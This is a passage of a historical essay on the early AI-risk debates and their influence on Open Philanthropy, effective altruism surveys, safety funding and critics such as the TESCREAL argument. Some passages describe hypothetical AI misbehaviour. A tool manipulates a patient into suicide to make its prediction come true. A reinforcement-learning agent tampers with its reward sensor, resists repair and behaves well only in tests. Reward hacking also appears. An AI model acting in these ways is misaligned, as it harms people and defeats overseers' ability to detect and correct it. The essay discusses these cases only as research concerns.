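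### What Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser replied

Yudkowsky answered the part about tools in June, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky 2012). He argued that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program. No machine can examine every possible action, so a tool must decide which ones to consider. Mathematicians and programmers needed about thirty years to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in twenty moves or fewer. A tool that could beat human planners at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would be much less like Google Maps.

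Explaining the answer would be no easier. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people might be unable to check that it would work. Its makers could tell it to prefer plans that people understand, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on the listener. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is unavoidable. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

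Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent. Good, Vinge and Minsky had thought about the problem without proposing tool AI, and plenty of software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy shares faster than a person could approve the order. In the comments, however, a reader named two well-known AI developers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, who did expect tool AI.

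Yudkowsky thought that judging whether a tool was safer than an agent required the same expertise as building a Friendly AI, so even if Karnofsky was right about tools, the world would need the specialists the institute hoped to recruit. In response to Karnofsky's estimate of a 90% chance of disaster, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred excellent reviewers would miss something, since he thought human wishes were complicated but not infinitely so. He wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if he had two hundred years to work on the problem and no penalty for wrong guesses. But he had no way to remove that penalty, which was Karnofsky's worry.

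To make his proposal more exact, Karnofsky suggested using a practical version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, to calculate a plan without carrying it out. People would print the plan, question the program about the consequences and change its goal until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts its sensor readings by combining a huge number of programs, and nobody can tell what those programs represent. AIXI's goals also concern only its sensor readings, so its makers could not tell it to produce something in the outside world.

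Yudkowsky was right that powerful AIs would be hard to interpret, and he and Tallinn were right that people would want agents. Companies first sold language models that mostly answered questions, then gave them tools and let them act. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests of these agents. Karnofsky was right that developers would learn a lot from experiments with weaker systems, and that very capable software could be useful before it acted much on its own. Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky foresaw that one model could serve as either a tool or an agent, depending on the program around it.

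Muehlhauser, who had run the institute since November 2011, conceded much more. He told Karnofsky before publication that the objections were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. When he began as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable asking anyone to donate. In a comment under the post, he listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a working list of donors, a list of research problems and several people who regularly checked the bank accounts.

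Yudkowsky replied that the improvements had required money. Muehlhauser disagreed, because many had cost very little and came from a beginner's guide to running non-profits. He blamed "a gap in general rationality", which was awkward to admit because the institute taught rationality. Yudkowsky answered that he had known he could not run the organisation and had relied on others who also failed.

In July Muehlhauser added a longer defence. He argued that the case for AI safety did not require a hard takeoff, since machines would eventually do most work anyway and might do things people disliked. He also admitted that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. Karnofsky thanked both men but kept to his decision. He thought that if the institute's mission was as broad as they now said, donors needed even better evidence that its staff were exceptional.

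The institute, soon renamed MIRI, did become more focused. It gave up its conference and began holding research workshops. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he would next describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. Paul Christiano, who later argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff, was developing a mathematical idea from one of the workshops.

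### Oxford and the career advisers

Meanwhile, the people around Karnofsky were becoming a movement. Giving What We Can and the career advice group 80,000 Hours became full-time organisations in 2012. They were part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared an Oxford office with Bostrom's institute, so people who had come to compare poverty charities worked beside researchers studying human extinction.

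William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. It first became known for suggesting that some graduates could do the most good by "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. This advice did not depend on a view about AI, because a banker could fund malaria nets or MIRI. The group later put more weight on choosing a problem and working on it directly, and by 2017 it ranked AI risk at or near the top of its list of problems.

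Karnofsky visited Britain in 2014 and 2015 and got to know more of these people. He had assumed that they relied on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, but he found that key staff at MIRI and Bostrom's institute usually argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. He was particularly impressed by how critically Shulman read other people's research.

Karnofsky did not entirely adopt Bostrom's priorities. In *Conversation on existential risk* (January 2014), Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky discussed whether extinction deserved its own category. Karnofsky preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks and did not want a sharp line between disasters that end humanity and those that do terrible damage without ending it.

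### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

Hardly anyone with relevant expertise supported MIRI, and this had weighed more with Karnofsky than any argument about tools. He assumed that computer scientists had good objections they had not bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, but did not seem to have a refutation. GiveWell Labs, soon renamed the Open Philanthropy Project, began a brief investigation in January 2014.

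Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made MIRI's case more clearly and carefully, but he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Friends told Karnofsky that many of Bostrom's points were new to AI researchers. He saw none of those researchers raise his own objection, that AI would be a tool, so he lost confidence in it.

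This account of the reception is one man's impression and partly second-hand. Some experts remained dismissive, including Andrew Ng, who said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Karnofsky had predicted that experts would have a rebuttal he found convincing, and he found none when the book gave them good reason to offer one.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI risk. Many leading researchers signed an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. A few days later Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research.

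Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation to wait for the conference. The letter was worded broadly enough for people who disagreed with Bostrom to sign it, so Karnofsky did not treat it as an endorsement of Bostrom's book. But after hearing reports from Puerto Rico, he decided that the strong hidden objections he had imagined did not exist. He then worried that the cause had become popular just as he came to believe in it, and that Musk's gift might have left other donors with little to do.

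Open Philanthropy examined the proposals researchers had submitted for Musk's money and found more good ones than the money would cover, so it added about $1.2 million. It also hired Daniel Dewey, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, to survey who was doing what in the field.

### The decision of 2016

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in May 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky applied the usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He wrote about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and avoided the word "superintelligence". He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and was more confident that it was at least 1%.

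Karnofsky separated the dangers into misuse, such as a dictator using AI to gain lasting power, and accidents. His example of an accident involved reinforcement learning, which DeepMind had used to train a program to play Atari games by rewarding it for a high score. A far more capable program, acting in the real world, might learn to tamper with the sensor that recorded its reward and then stop people from repairing it. It might behave well in every test because it had not yet learned enough to do this. He did not think catastrophic accidents were very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the possible harm justified the work.

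Tractability had long been Karnofsky's main doubt, and he still thought that transformative AI might be more than a century away. But researchers could now describe technical problems to study on existing systems. Even if their first results proved useless, the money would still have helped train people for later work. He also feared doing harm, because exaggerated warnings might lead to premature regulation or turn AI researchers against the whole subject.

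Before deciding, Open Philanthropy asked to speak to 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those it interviewed had not spent much time on the question. The interviews were good evidence that experts had no ready, shared refutation of Bostrom's argument, but weak evidence that they agreed with him.

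### Old reasons and new ones

The decision kept several ideas from the early debates. Karnofsky believed, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued, that a capable AI need not share human aims and that programmers might fail to specify what they wanted. He also accepted that a dangerous system might look safe in tests. A sudden takeoff now had a much smaller part in the case. It would make the risks worse, but they did not depend on it. The case also no longer included the plan to prove one machine Friendly before switching it on, which Karnofsky had attacked in 2012.

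Other reasons were new. Reinforcement learning suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools, and deep learning produced systems whose reasoning nobody could easily inspect. In 2012, Karnofsky had thought both developments possible but unlikely. They are better evidence than the book's reception because they concern the machines themselves. Support from Russell and other AI researchers also let donors fund work on the subject through people with conventional qualifications.

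In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky described a broader change in his thinking. He had once distrusted any plan to improve the world that nobody could test and correct along the way. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science had persuaded him that people sometimes achieve a great deal by reasoning alone. In the longer account he mentioned Jeremy Bentham, whose simple arguments led him to support women's rights and the decriminalisation of homosexuality, positions that shocked his contemporaries. Bentham is an encouraging example, but people are less likely to remember thinkers whose simple arguments led nowhere.

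Karnofsky also decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought about the problem more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He may well have been right, but it meant that he no longer gave much weight to the absence of outside experts, once his main reason for doubt, and would rely more on people who already believed in the cause. He acknowledged the danger of an "echo chamber". He shared a house with Beckstead, who had moved from Bostrom's institute to Open Philanthropy, but he considered his social life a minor influence.

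### The first large grants

The sums show how far the new reasons had changed the choice of whom to support.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose or main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Robin Hanson, George Mason University | about $277,000 | Study of how AI might develop gradually |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | about $5.6 million | Academic research on AI safety under Stuart Russell |
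| September 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support, despite doubts about its research |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | A chance to influence the company's approach to safety |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | A very favourable outside review of one result |

Russell's new centre received about eleven times as much as MIRI that year. Open Philanthropy had asked its technical advisers and outside researchers to review MIRI's papers, and most were unimpressed by its progress. It made the grant to MIRI partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem early and might be right about an approach few others were trying. A year later, an outstanding machine learning researcher strongly praised MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy was also supporting more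 groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

The OpenAI grant, which Open Philanthropy announced in March 2017, was sixty times as large as MIRI's first one. (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* dates it to 2016.) OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory that already had wealthy backers. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The announcement disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, also advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Amodei, who had doubted the idea of defusing a bomb in 2011, was now among the people funders trusted to work on AI safety.

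Hanson's grant was much smaller. He planned to write a book about a future in which AI grows out of the steady accumulation of ordinary software, much as he had argued it would when debating Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy did not think this was necessarily the most likely future, but it wanted the data he would collect and hoped that others would analyse their own scenarios in the same way.

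## What surveys and grant records show

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in May 2016, most effective altruists ranked other causes higher. In a survey the next year, 41% of respondents chose global poverty as the top priority and only 16% chose AI. By 2024, AI had caught up with poverty. Surveys, grant records and headcounts can show when such changes happened and how large they were, which one leader's memoir cannot. They show much less about the reasons for them, and survey respondents often differ from non-respondents.

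### The early LessWrong surveys

LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, but AI was not the catastrophe its members considered most likely in the site's 2011 survey. According to *2011 Survey Results*, 194 of the 1,090 respondents (17.8%) chose an engineered pandemic, 180 (16.5%) chose unfriendly AI, and 151 chose nuclear war. A year later AI fell to third with 13.5%, behind an engineered pandemic (23%) and environmental collapse (14.5%).

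The question covered disasters before 2100, and the median respondent in 2011 did not expect the Singularity until 2080, which left little time for AI to cause one. About 30% of respondents had also never looked at Yudkowsky's Sequences or had only glanced at them, while 23% had read almost all of them. A reader who analysed 822 responses found that people with stronger ties to the site were more likely to choose AI. Yudkowsky's essays may have persuaded them, or people who already feared AI may have stayed longer and read more.

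### AI catches up with poverty

Volunteers ran the first survey of effective altruists in May 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, found 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists, when Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours thought there were only one or two thousand in the world. Respondents could name as many causes as they liked. Later surveys asked respondents to rate each cause on a five-point scale from "no resources" to "top priority". McCormick (2017) reported the 2017 results, Elsey and Moss (2024) reported the 2022 results in *EA Survey*, and Pedersen and Moss reported the 2024 results in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*.

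| Survey | Answers | What the percentages count | AI or long-term causes | Poverty or other near-term human causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | People who supported the cause | 41% (AI) | 71% (poverty) |
| 2017 | about 1,470 | People who called it the top priority | 16% (AI) | 41% (poverty) |
| 2022 | about 3,000 | People who gave only this group their highest rating | 38% (long-term) | 21% (near-term) |
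| 2024 | about 1,850 | People who called it a top priority | 35% (AI) | 30% (global health and poverty) |

The survey questions changed over time, so the rows are not a single series. The share of respondents giving AI the highest rating roughly doubled between 2017 and 2024, which is the clearest comparison. Opposition had already faded by 2017, when about 6% wanted to spend nothing on AI, down from about 16% in the earlier surveys.

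The way a survey groups causes can determine which one ranks first. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, poverty came first when people rated causes separately, followed by climate change and AI. When they had to choose one of five broad areas, 40.8% chose the long-term future, more than any other area. Listing AI, pandemics and nuclear war separately splits the votes of people who worry about extinction in general. But this does not explain poverty's lead in 2017, when 237 people put AI first and 150 put other risks to the far future first. Even if nobody chose both, that is only 387 people, compared with 601 for poverty.

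More committed effective altruists favour AI more strongly. In 2022, 47% of people who considered themselves highly engaged gave their highest rating only to long-term causes, and 13% gave it only to near-term ones. Among less engaged people, the figures were 26% and 31%. AI also had more support in the San Francisco Bay Area, where MIRI and Open Philanthropy were based. In 2017, 62.7% of respondents there rated it a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere.

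Committed effective altruists are also more likely to take the survey. In a comment on Moss and Schmiess's *EA Survey 2020*, Moss wrote that the wider community probably contains more people who reject longtermism than the results suggest. The surveys are therefore a better guide to people who run local groups and attend conferences than to everyone who gives to a charity that effective altruists recommend.

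### How much came from LessWrong

In the 2014 survey, 255 of the 813 respondents (31%) had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. The share among all effective altruists was probably lower. The organisers advertised the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours, and more respondents came from LessWrong than from any other site.

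Support for AI work had grown by 2024, but LessWrong's share was below 10%, so new recruits from LessWrong cannot explain most of the growth. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2019 that LessWrong members' odds of calling AI a top priority were 2.5 times those of other respondents (95% range 1.8 to 3.4), after allowing for differences such as gender and politics. But its models explained little of the variation between people.

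80,000 Hours partly took over LessWrong's role. The share of respondents who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours rose from about 5% in 2014 to nearly 16% in 2024. People who became involved through 80,000 Hours were also more likely to favour AI safety as a cause, as the organisation did. The ideas from the early debates could therefore reach newcomers who had never read Yudkowsky or Hanson. The surveys had no question about which arguments had persuaded people, so they cannot show how often this happened.

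### Changed minds or changed membership

AI could rise in the surveys because members changed their minds, because new members already cared about it, or because people who disagreed left. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to follow the same people over time. Hurford and Barnett (2017) did this for 184 people who answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Thirty-six raised AI to a top or near-top priority and seven stopped rating it that highly, a net gain of 29. Poverty gained nine people and lost 17.

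Some members changed their minds in the same direction as Karnofsky. In 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said they had switched causes since joining. Of those who named the cause they had left, 57% named poverty. Both findings leave out anyone who had stopped answering surveys. A commenter on the 2020 results knew many people who had lost interest because the movement was replacing concrete good with what they saw as speculation. Moss agreed that departures might explain part of the pattern. In 2019, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in the movement.

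The changes are also hard to link to particular events. Ratings for most causes peaked in 2020, and Pedersen and Moss suggested that the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine had probably contributed. But Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, too late to affect a 2020 survey.

The surveys provide some evidence about whether the moral argument mattered. Between 2022 and 2024, agreement that effects on the very long-term future matter most fell slightly, while support for work on AI risk rose. One reader argued that people who expect dangerous AI within ten years can prioritize it without caring about distant generations. Moss replied that respondents who rated AI risk highly still wanted to give almost twice as much as others to long-term causes. That category included global catastrophes, so someone who feared dying in one could also have chosen it. However, people who explicitly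 agreed with longtermism also rated AI risk higher, which suggests that Bostrom and Beckstead's reasoning still mattered to many of them.

### From a few rich donors to a large funder

Before effective altruism existed, a few wealthy people paid for most work on AI risk. Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the Singularity Institute's start, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it $100,000 in 2006. *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as the main funders up to 2012. The institute's budget in 2009 was just over $500,000. Thiel appears to have last donated to the field in 2015, just before Open Philanthropy began spending much larger sums.

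Ordinary effective altruists were slower to give to AI work. In the 2014 survey, 211 people reported donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI. In 2015 and 2016, far-future organisations received the least money of any cause from survey respondents, although the questionnaire listed only two of them. Even the twenty largest donors in the 2017 survey gave mostly to poverty charities. Open Philanthropy therefore made its decision before most members had changed their own giving, and it did not need their approval to spend its money.

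In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. The grant averaged $11 million a year, about twenty times the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget. Tallinn's giving rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, largely because the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had risen sharply. Much of that money went to AI safety. Cryptocurrency had also made several of MIRI's donors rich in 2017.

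The next big donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, depended even more on cryptocurrency. He was an effective altruist who was earning to give, and he ran the crypto exchange FTX. In 2022 its charitable Future Fund, led by Nick Beckstead, began making grants for AI safety and other long-term causes. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues also led a large investment in Anthropic. FTX's collapse that November ended the fund and left the future of the projects it had started uncertain. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

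The field kept growing after the loss. *Field Building Analysis*, an unsigned wiki page, puts charitable spending on AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. This second-hand figure is useful only as an order of magnitude, but it is more than 200 times the Singularity Institute's budget fifteen years earlier, and it excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Effective altruists' support for AI as a cause also kept rising after the collapse. Their 2022 survey was under way when FTX failed, and AI and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings had risen by 2024.

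Members wanted AI to have a larger share of the money than it had been getting. About 600 people answered an extra survey in the winter of 2023–24, and on average they would have given AI 23.2% of effective altruism's resources and global health 29.7%. Elsey and Moss compared these answers with Todd's estimates of spending in 2019, when AI had received a smaller share and global health a larger one. The comparison is loose because spending could have changed over the next four years. Leaders of effective altruist organisations, surveyed in 2019, wanted to give AI an even larger share than the members later did, which fits the pattern of leaders turning to AI before members.

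### How many people worked on AI safety

Very few people worked on AI risk full time in 2011. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put the number in 2022 at about 400, of whom 300 did technical research and 100 worked on subjects such as policy. The same author's count for 2025 was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. That is about the number of people Todd had thought were in the whole effective altruism movement in 2014.

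The total depends on who counts as an AI safety researcher. Readers of the 2022 estimate objected that the Future of Life Institute mainly did policy work and that only a few people at Georgetown's centre worked on safety. The author cut the figure for the research group Epoch from ten to four. The technical count is probably more reliable, because it is easier to tell whether someone studies how to control an AI than whether policy work is about catastrophe. Neither figure measures how much the researchers achieved.

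### What AI researchers thought

Karnofsky had once assumed that AI experts had good reasons for ignoring the danger. As of 2008, hardly anyone had asked them about it. At a conference on catastrophic risks that Bostrom's institute held in Oxford that year, the median participant gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and gave nanotechnology weapons the same chance. But people who attend such a conference are likely to take these risks seriously already.

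Later surveys asked more AI researchers, though a smaller share of them replied each time.

| Survey | People invited | Answers | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | about 550 | 170 (31%) | Around 7% among technical researchers, around 20% among people in more speculative fields |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 1,634 | 355 (22%) | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 (14%) | Median 5% |

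The figures in the top row come from Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Bostrom ran that survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller while writing *Superintelligence*. The people who studied the distant future of AI were the most worried, much as the most engaged effective altruists are.

*AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) charts how each researcher in the 2016 survey divided the chances between good and bad results from AI that could do everything people can. The median researcher gave a 5% probability to an extremely catastrophic outcome. Most of the researchers thought that things would probably turn out well but still left a one-in-twenty chance of something like extinction. The result is often misreported, as when Astral Codex Ten wrote that 5% of the experts predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome.

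The 2023 survey produced the same median, though AI had advanced enormously in the seven years between. Researchers may hold a stable view, or they may choose 5% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. In the second case, the surveys are a better measure of how many researchers take the danger seriously than of the danger itself.

Some researchers refused to take part because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others who shared this view also declined, the median is too high.

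AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a narrower version of this objection. It reports that 95% of people who began the survey finished it. If the 5% who gave up were the least worried of all, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped one of the questions about extinction, the median would still be 5%. This calculation is sound, but it leaves out the roughly 17,000 people who never started, and their views could move the median either way. Whatever the others believed, more than a thousand AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

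## How historians and critics explain the influence of the debates

Some people learned to worry about AI from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, often at second hand, and others began to worry after watching what AI systems could do. The growth in support for AI safety does not show which of these mattered more. Social scientists, philosophers, journalists and participants have tried to explain how an argument on a mailing list came to influence companies and governments. Most of their accounts give Yudkowsky and Bostrom a leading part, and few mention Hanson, who thought a sudden takeover very unlikely.

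### How a community spreads its ideas

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced the community to the early 2000s and examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities support one another. For example, a reader may change careers because of a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon, then publish safety research on the forum where the forecast appeared.

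The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student realises only later that the same community influences what companies, universities, journalists and politicians think about AI. Someone could follow this path without hearing of Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky.

Ahmed and colleagues wrote that the ideas entered the mainstream in 2022, partly because Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for so many of the community's projects. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, just after the fund collapsed, and the chatbot may have done more than the grants to bring about the news coverage that followed. Ahmed and colleagues also deliberately chose not to study other communities. Most young research fields have forums, prizes and close friendships, so only a comparison with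 them could show whether AI safety is unusually closed.

### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination by software that recognises faces or helps allocate medical care. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held since 2020, and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The separation is not complete, however, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

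In their account, safety research began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, then turned the two men's fears into problems that engineers could study. One was "negative side effects", the damage a machine does while pursuing its task, which is the paperclip problem on a small scale. Another was "reward hacking", in which a program scores well without doing what its makers wanted. Co-authorship data cannot confirm this history, but it is plausible because Amodei had discussed the Singularity Institute's ideas with Tallinn and Karnofsky in 2011.

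In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined more than 69,000 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers a year to about 1,300, and overtook the share about ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The method exaggerates this contrast because a language model assigned each paper to a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while the definition of safety did not. A paper mainly about racial bias was therefore very unlikely to be counted as safety.

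Many ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms happening now. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told Rolling Stone that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination." The conference figures don't show that safety took people or money from ethics, because the total number of papers nearly tripled in the same period. Leading AI companies' safety frameworks show a narrow focus more clearly, since most set limits for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, Nvidia and Cohere.

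The early debates may explain this choice of dangers, but so may convenience, since a company may find it easier to promise to prevent a future catastrophe than to answer for a present harm. De and colleagues (2026) describe safety as a "strategic discourse" used by organisations with the resources to steer public opinion. AI safety need not have so narrow a scope. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simplest definition, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, and argue that it conflicts with how people in the field talk about their work.

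Isolation may also have lowered the field's standards. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided the drawbacks of universities but perhaps lost some of the strengths of universities too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent test of its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and only one person judged the papers.

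### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the field's origins much further back. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Torres is a philosopher who once supported longtermism and now considers it dangerous. Their term "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to Extropianism, and Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays.

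In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that much of the drive to build AGI comes from these movements, which inherited their values from twentieth-century eugenics. Eugenicists in Britain and America wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two traditions, because he popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism and contempt for disabled and poor people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They write that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders escape accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety procedures.

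On this account, the early debates were less a cause than a symptom, because the fear of superintelligence and the wish to build it have the same intellectual origins. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and "accelerationists", who want faster AI development, have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

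The personal connections are well documented. All three debaters wrote for the Extropians list, and Bostrom helped found a transhumanist association. In 1996 Bostrom also wrote to the list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023, when he expected someone to publicise the email. He repudiated it and called the slur repulsive, but wrote that he would leave it to others to decide whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Many critics thought this made the apology worse. Bostrom later reported that an Oxford investigation had found the apology sincere and concluded that he was not a racist.

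The email is evidence about Bostrom's views in his early twenties and about what a member felt able to write on the list, but it doesn't show that racism shaped the argument about superintelligence, which does not depend on any difference between human groups. The link to eugenics also needs qualifying, because Max More thought parents' freedom to choose separated his plans from the forced sterilisations of the 1920s. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes his forecast that parents would choose their children's genes, with "no authoritarian government control". His critics can answer that he still expected parents to breed out what they considered deficiencies.

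Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the label identifies assumptions which people in Silicon Valley often fail to notice, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan thinks Torres writes as if everyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs accepts them all. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, yet Gebru and Torres put both under the same heading. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies. Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, a position much closer to Yudkowsky's than Andreessen's is. Andreessen seems to have enjoyed the label, and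 for a time he called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

Even an accurate history of who influenced whom would not show whether AI is dangerous. Statisticians still use correlation and regression, which leading eugenicists developed, because the methods work. The history is more useful for explaining which questions the field neglected, and on that point it is consistent with the conference data.

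### Histories by participants and journalists

People inside the field have given surprisingly modest accounts of its founders. Muehlhauser credited many people in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, although he was running Yudkowsky's institute when he compiled it. When a reader asked why he had spent time on old books, he answered that history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship". His account is more credible because his institute had much to gain from such worship.

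Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone divide the history of AI safety into three eras: speculation before 2000, more formal arguments until 2014, and increasingly experimental work since. They research AI safety themselves, and an account in which the field becomes more rigorous reflects well on the people who work in it now. They describe the attention from *Superintelligence* and from the success of neural networks as "a rallying cry for research talent and funding". The book and the neural network successes came within a couple of years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much the book would have achieved alone.

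Academic histories also tend to credit people who published in forms that academics cite. Navaie says Bostrom's work of 2011 and 2014 was the first to present alignment as a preventive programme separate from building more capable AI, although Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* had come out in 2001.

The novelist and technology journalist Jon Evans tells the most colourful version. Evans (2022) begins *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* with "a teenage supergenius" who joined a mailing list, and promises to follow the consequences through *Harry Potter* to effective altruism, the AI risk movement, "bizarre cults" and the birth of Bitcoin. These people were connected, but starting with one boy makes everything afterwards look like his doing. Yudkowsky's readers joined effective altruism in large numbers, as the 2014 survey showed, but they did not start it alone. GiveWell's founders came from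 finance, and Giving What We Can came from Oxford philosophers concerned with poverty. Max More makes an even larger claim for the list he helped to create, writing in his comment for Roots of Progress that Hal Finney and other Extropians "created Bitcoin". Finney was one of its first users, but nobody has established who invented it.

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, is openly hostile to these ideas. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) argues that predictions of superintelligence and space settlement rest on poor science, and that rich technologists like these predictions because they make present problems seem small. His account helps explain why the ideas appealed to billionaires, but is less useful for explaining their appeal to researchers who were not wealthy.

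### From the debates to the AI companies

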